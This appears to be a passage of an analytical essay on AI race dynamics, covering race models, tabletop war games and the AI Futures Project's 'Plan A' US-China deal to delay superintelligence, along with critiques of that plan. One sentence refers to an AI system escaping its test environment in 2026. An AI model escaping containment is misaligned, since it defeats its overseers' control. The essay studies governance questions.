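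Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the effect of information depends on the kind of race. It plausibly matters how reliably a small lead decides the outcome. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, so a team that is slightly behind can win by giving up slightly more safety. If the lower-scoring team often won by luck, cutting safety would help a team less, and news that the race was close would do less harm.

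A published forecast can affect a race like this by changing what developers believe about each other's capabilities or about the danger. The AI Futures Project's estimate that the top US developers were at most two months apart in 2025 would make the race more dangerous if they had thought the gap was larger, but would have no effect if they already knew. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows exactly how much risk it adds by cutting safety, but a manager who had underestimated that risk might read *AI 2027* and cut less. The same scenario could therefore give a developer a reason to cut safety, by describing a close race, and a reason not to, by describing how the race ends.

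The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against the simplest version of the model. In that version, two developers who know they are level choose no safety at all, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training with rivals close behind. Since the pauses were mostly short, they show only that this extreme case is wrong. A better check would compare how long developers test finished models when a rival is close and when it is far behind. If testing time doesn't fall as the gap closes, the modelled response is wrong. The comparison would have to allow for models becoming more dangerous over time, which is a reason to test for longer whatever rivals do.

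### Tabletop exercises

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, small teams play governments and AI companies. They choose research projects and policies in each round, and a facilitator works out the results, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators learned from 43 games over four years. Races between players destabilised the simulated world, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements but found them hard to maintain. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

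While preparing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project ran more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people. Participants played the leading developer, its competitors, the American and Chinese governments, and the AI systems.

These games are poor evidence of how often real developers would race. Players don't lose a company or a career if cutting safety goes wrong. The rules determine how much players gain by racing, so a facilitator who expects racing to benefit developers may write rules that reward it. People who volunteer for an exercise about AI catastrophe are also more likely than most executives to take the danger seriously, which could make them more cautious than the people they play.

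The samples are also small. If developers slowed down in 6 of 12 games, for example, the 95% interval for the true frequency would be 21% to 79%, even assuming that the games were independent and the players behaved exactly as real managers would. Games with the same rules and facilitators aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Exercises are much better at finding moves that a forecaster has left out. A move that players make in a fifth of games has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 12 games, and a move they make in one game in twenty has a 46% chance. For example, the spending rule has no term for theft, but a developer that could steal a rival's model would have less reason to match the rival's budget. A forecaster who sees theft in even one game can add a branch for it and then look elsewhere for evidence of how likely it is.

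A facilitator can check whether a game's results depend on who plays by running it with both former executives and students. If the executives stop to investigate a security breach while the students keep training their model, the students' choices shouldn't go into a scenario as a developer's response. Facilitators who recorded how players reacted to an AI system escaping its test environment could also compare those reactions with what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

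### *AI 2040: Plan A*

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, recommends a deal between the US and China to delay superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else follows their own interests, including by trying to thwart the US. The AI Futures Project counts it against a plan if it works only when a major actor behaves "significantly contrary to its incentives". China's agreement to the deal therefore has to fit its incentives, whereas the scenario simply assumes that the US government chooses well.

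The deal has four main stages:

1. The US and China declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*.
2. The two countries take joint control of new chips and trace existing ones, which go into data centres that both sides can inspect.
3. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models, up to a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate.
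4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the best human experts. They use those systems to work on making AI safe, until people hand some powers to AI around 2040.

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a runaway acceleration in AI research, which is one reason the plan doesn't delay superintelligence for much longer. If inspectors found only 90%, a secret project could have almost seven times as much compute. Officials could test the 98.5% estimate by hiding chips for inspectors to find before anyone had to rely on it.

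In its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project simulates the leading developer's training run because a developer can't benefit fully from a better training method until it has used that method to train a model. Suppose the next model needs 10²⁷ FLOP and the developer's cluster performs 10²⁵ FLOP a day. The run would take 100 days. If a treaty cut the cluster to a tenth of its size, the developer could wait 1,000 days or train a model with a tenth of the compute. Either way, new methods would take longer to produce better AI. Simulating the training run made takeoff somewhat slower in the model, even without a treaty.

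After the initial pause, however, Plan A mostly slows algorithmic progress. In the AI Futures Project's supplement, the world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 OOM a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 OOM a year from 2034 to 2040. Growth of 0.7 OOM a year is 5×, as fast as the recent trend in the largest training runs and more than twice the 2.25× a year that Dean projected for the world's stock up to 2027. According to the interview summary *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario's economy also doubles roughly every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

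### Objections to the buildout

Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this compute would make a failed deal far more dangerous. The AI Futures Project estimates that 10 times as much compute makes a software-driven acceleration about 5 times faster. Compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the acceleration would be 25 times faster than without the buildout, and a year of progress could take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the acceleration would be about 600 times faster, and a year of progress could take less than a day.

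These figures depend heavily on the fivefold estimate, which means speed is proportional to compute to the power of 0.7. If the power were 0.4, the speed-up would be about 6-fold in 2033 and 40-fold in 2040. In the law of motion for algorithmic progress, this power is λ when AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to compute. Experiments that measured how much faster automated researchers improve algorithms with 10 times the compute would therefore test both the plan and the objection to it.

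Plan A relies on deterrence. It would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's if the other broke the deal. Davidson doubts that either would carry out the threat. If the US had secretly broken the deal and was already ahead, China would lose its own data centres in return for attacking, and the US might already have copied its models elsewhere. China would attack only if it thought a race was more dangerous than that loss, and a later Chinese leader might not think so. A war game could test whether players in China's position attack, though they would have much less to lose than real leaders.

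The AI Futures Project knew about this problem when it published the plan. Davidson's alternative is to ban new compute and chip factories at first and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could build more compute later, but would find it very hard to destroy any excess. However, software is easier to steal than data centres. Adding compute may also be safer than improving software, because developers can run large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. Davidson leans towards software first but isn't sure.

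Other critics doubt that governments could bring about the conditions the plan needs. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that an American president couldn't quickly compel private laboratories to comply, because Congress, the courts, federal agencies and the states all have powers over them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the scenario's economic projections too optimistic, but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. Slower growth would also weaken Davidson's objection, since investors who earned less from AI would probably pay for fewer chips.

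### How companies respond to Plan A

Plan A also predicts that companies will spend less effort looking for better algorithms, because they won't be able to keep their discoveries to themselves. They must publish everything about their models except the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement replied that companies would still gain from being first. According to another commenter, Romeo Dean accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. A third doubted that regulators could slow progress more than twofold, because small agencies would struggle to tell dangerous methods from harmless ones while dealing with every other complaint about AI.

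If efficiency would otherwise have grown 3× a year, a twofold slowdown would leave effective compute growing almost 9× a year between 2030 and 2033, unless the capability ceiling held companies back. Most of the restraint would then come from the ceiling, and inspectors would need to measure capabilities reliably before each new model went into use.

Governments could test the prediction about publication by requiring a few companies to publish their methods and checking whether they then spent less on algorithm research than similar companies with no such duty. If they spent just as much, the model of developers behind this part of the plan would be wrong. The test would work only if the companies believed the rule was permanent, since a company that expected to regain its secrecy in a year would have good reason to keep its researchers.

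The scenario's influence is harder to test, because readers can't score a recommendation as they would a forecast. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" to an audience that probably won't listen. But a detailed plan can help two governments that would each accept a deal only if the other did, because it shows each what the other would be agreeing to. To find out whether the plan had helped, researchers would need to see officials use its terms, such as joint inspection of chips, in negotiations, and check that those officials weren't already proposing them before July 2026.
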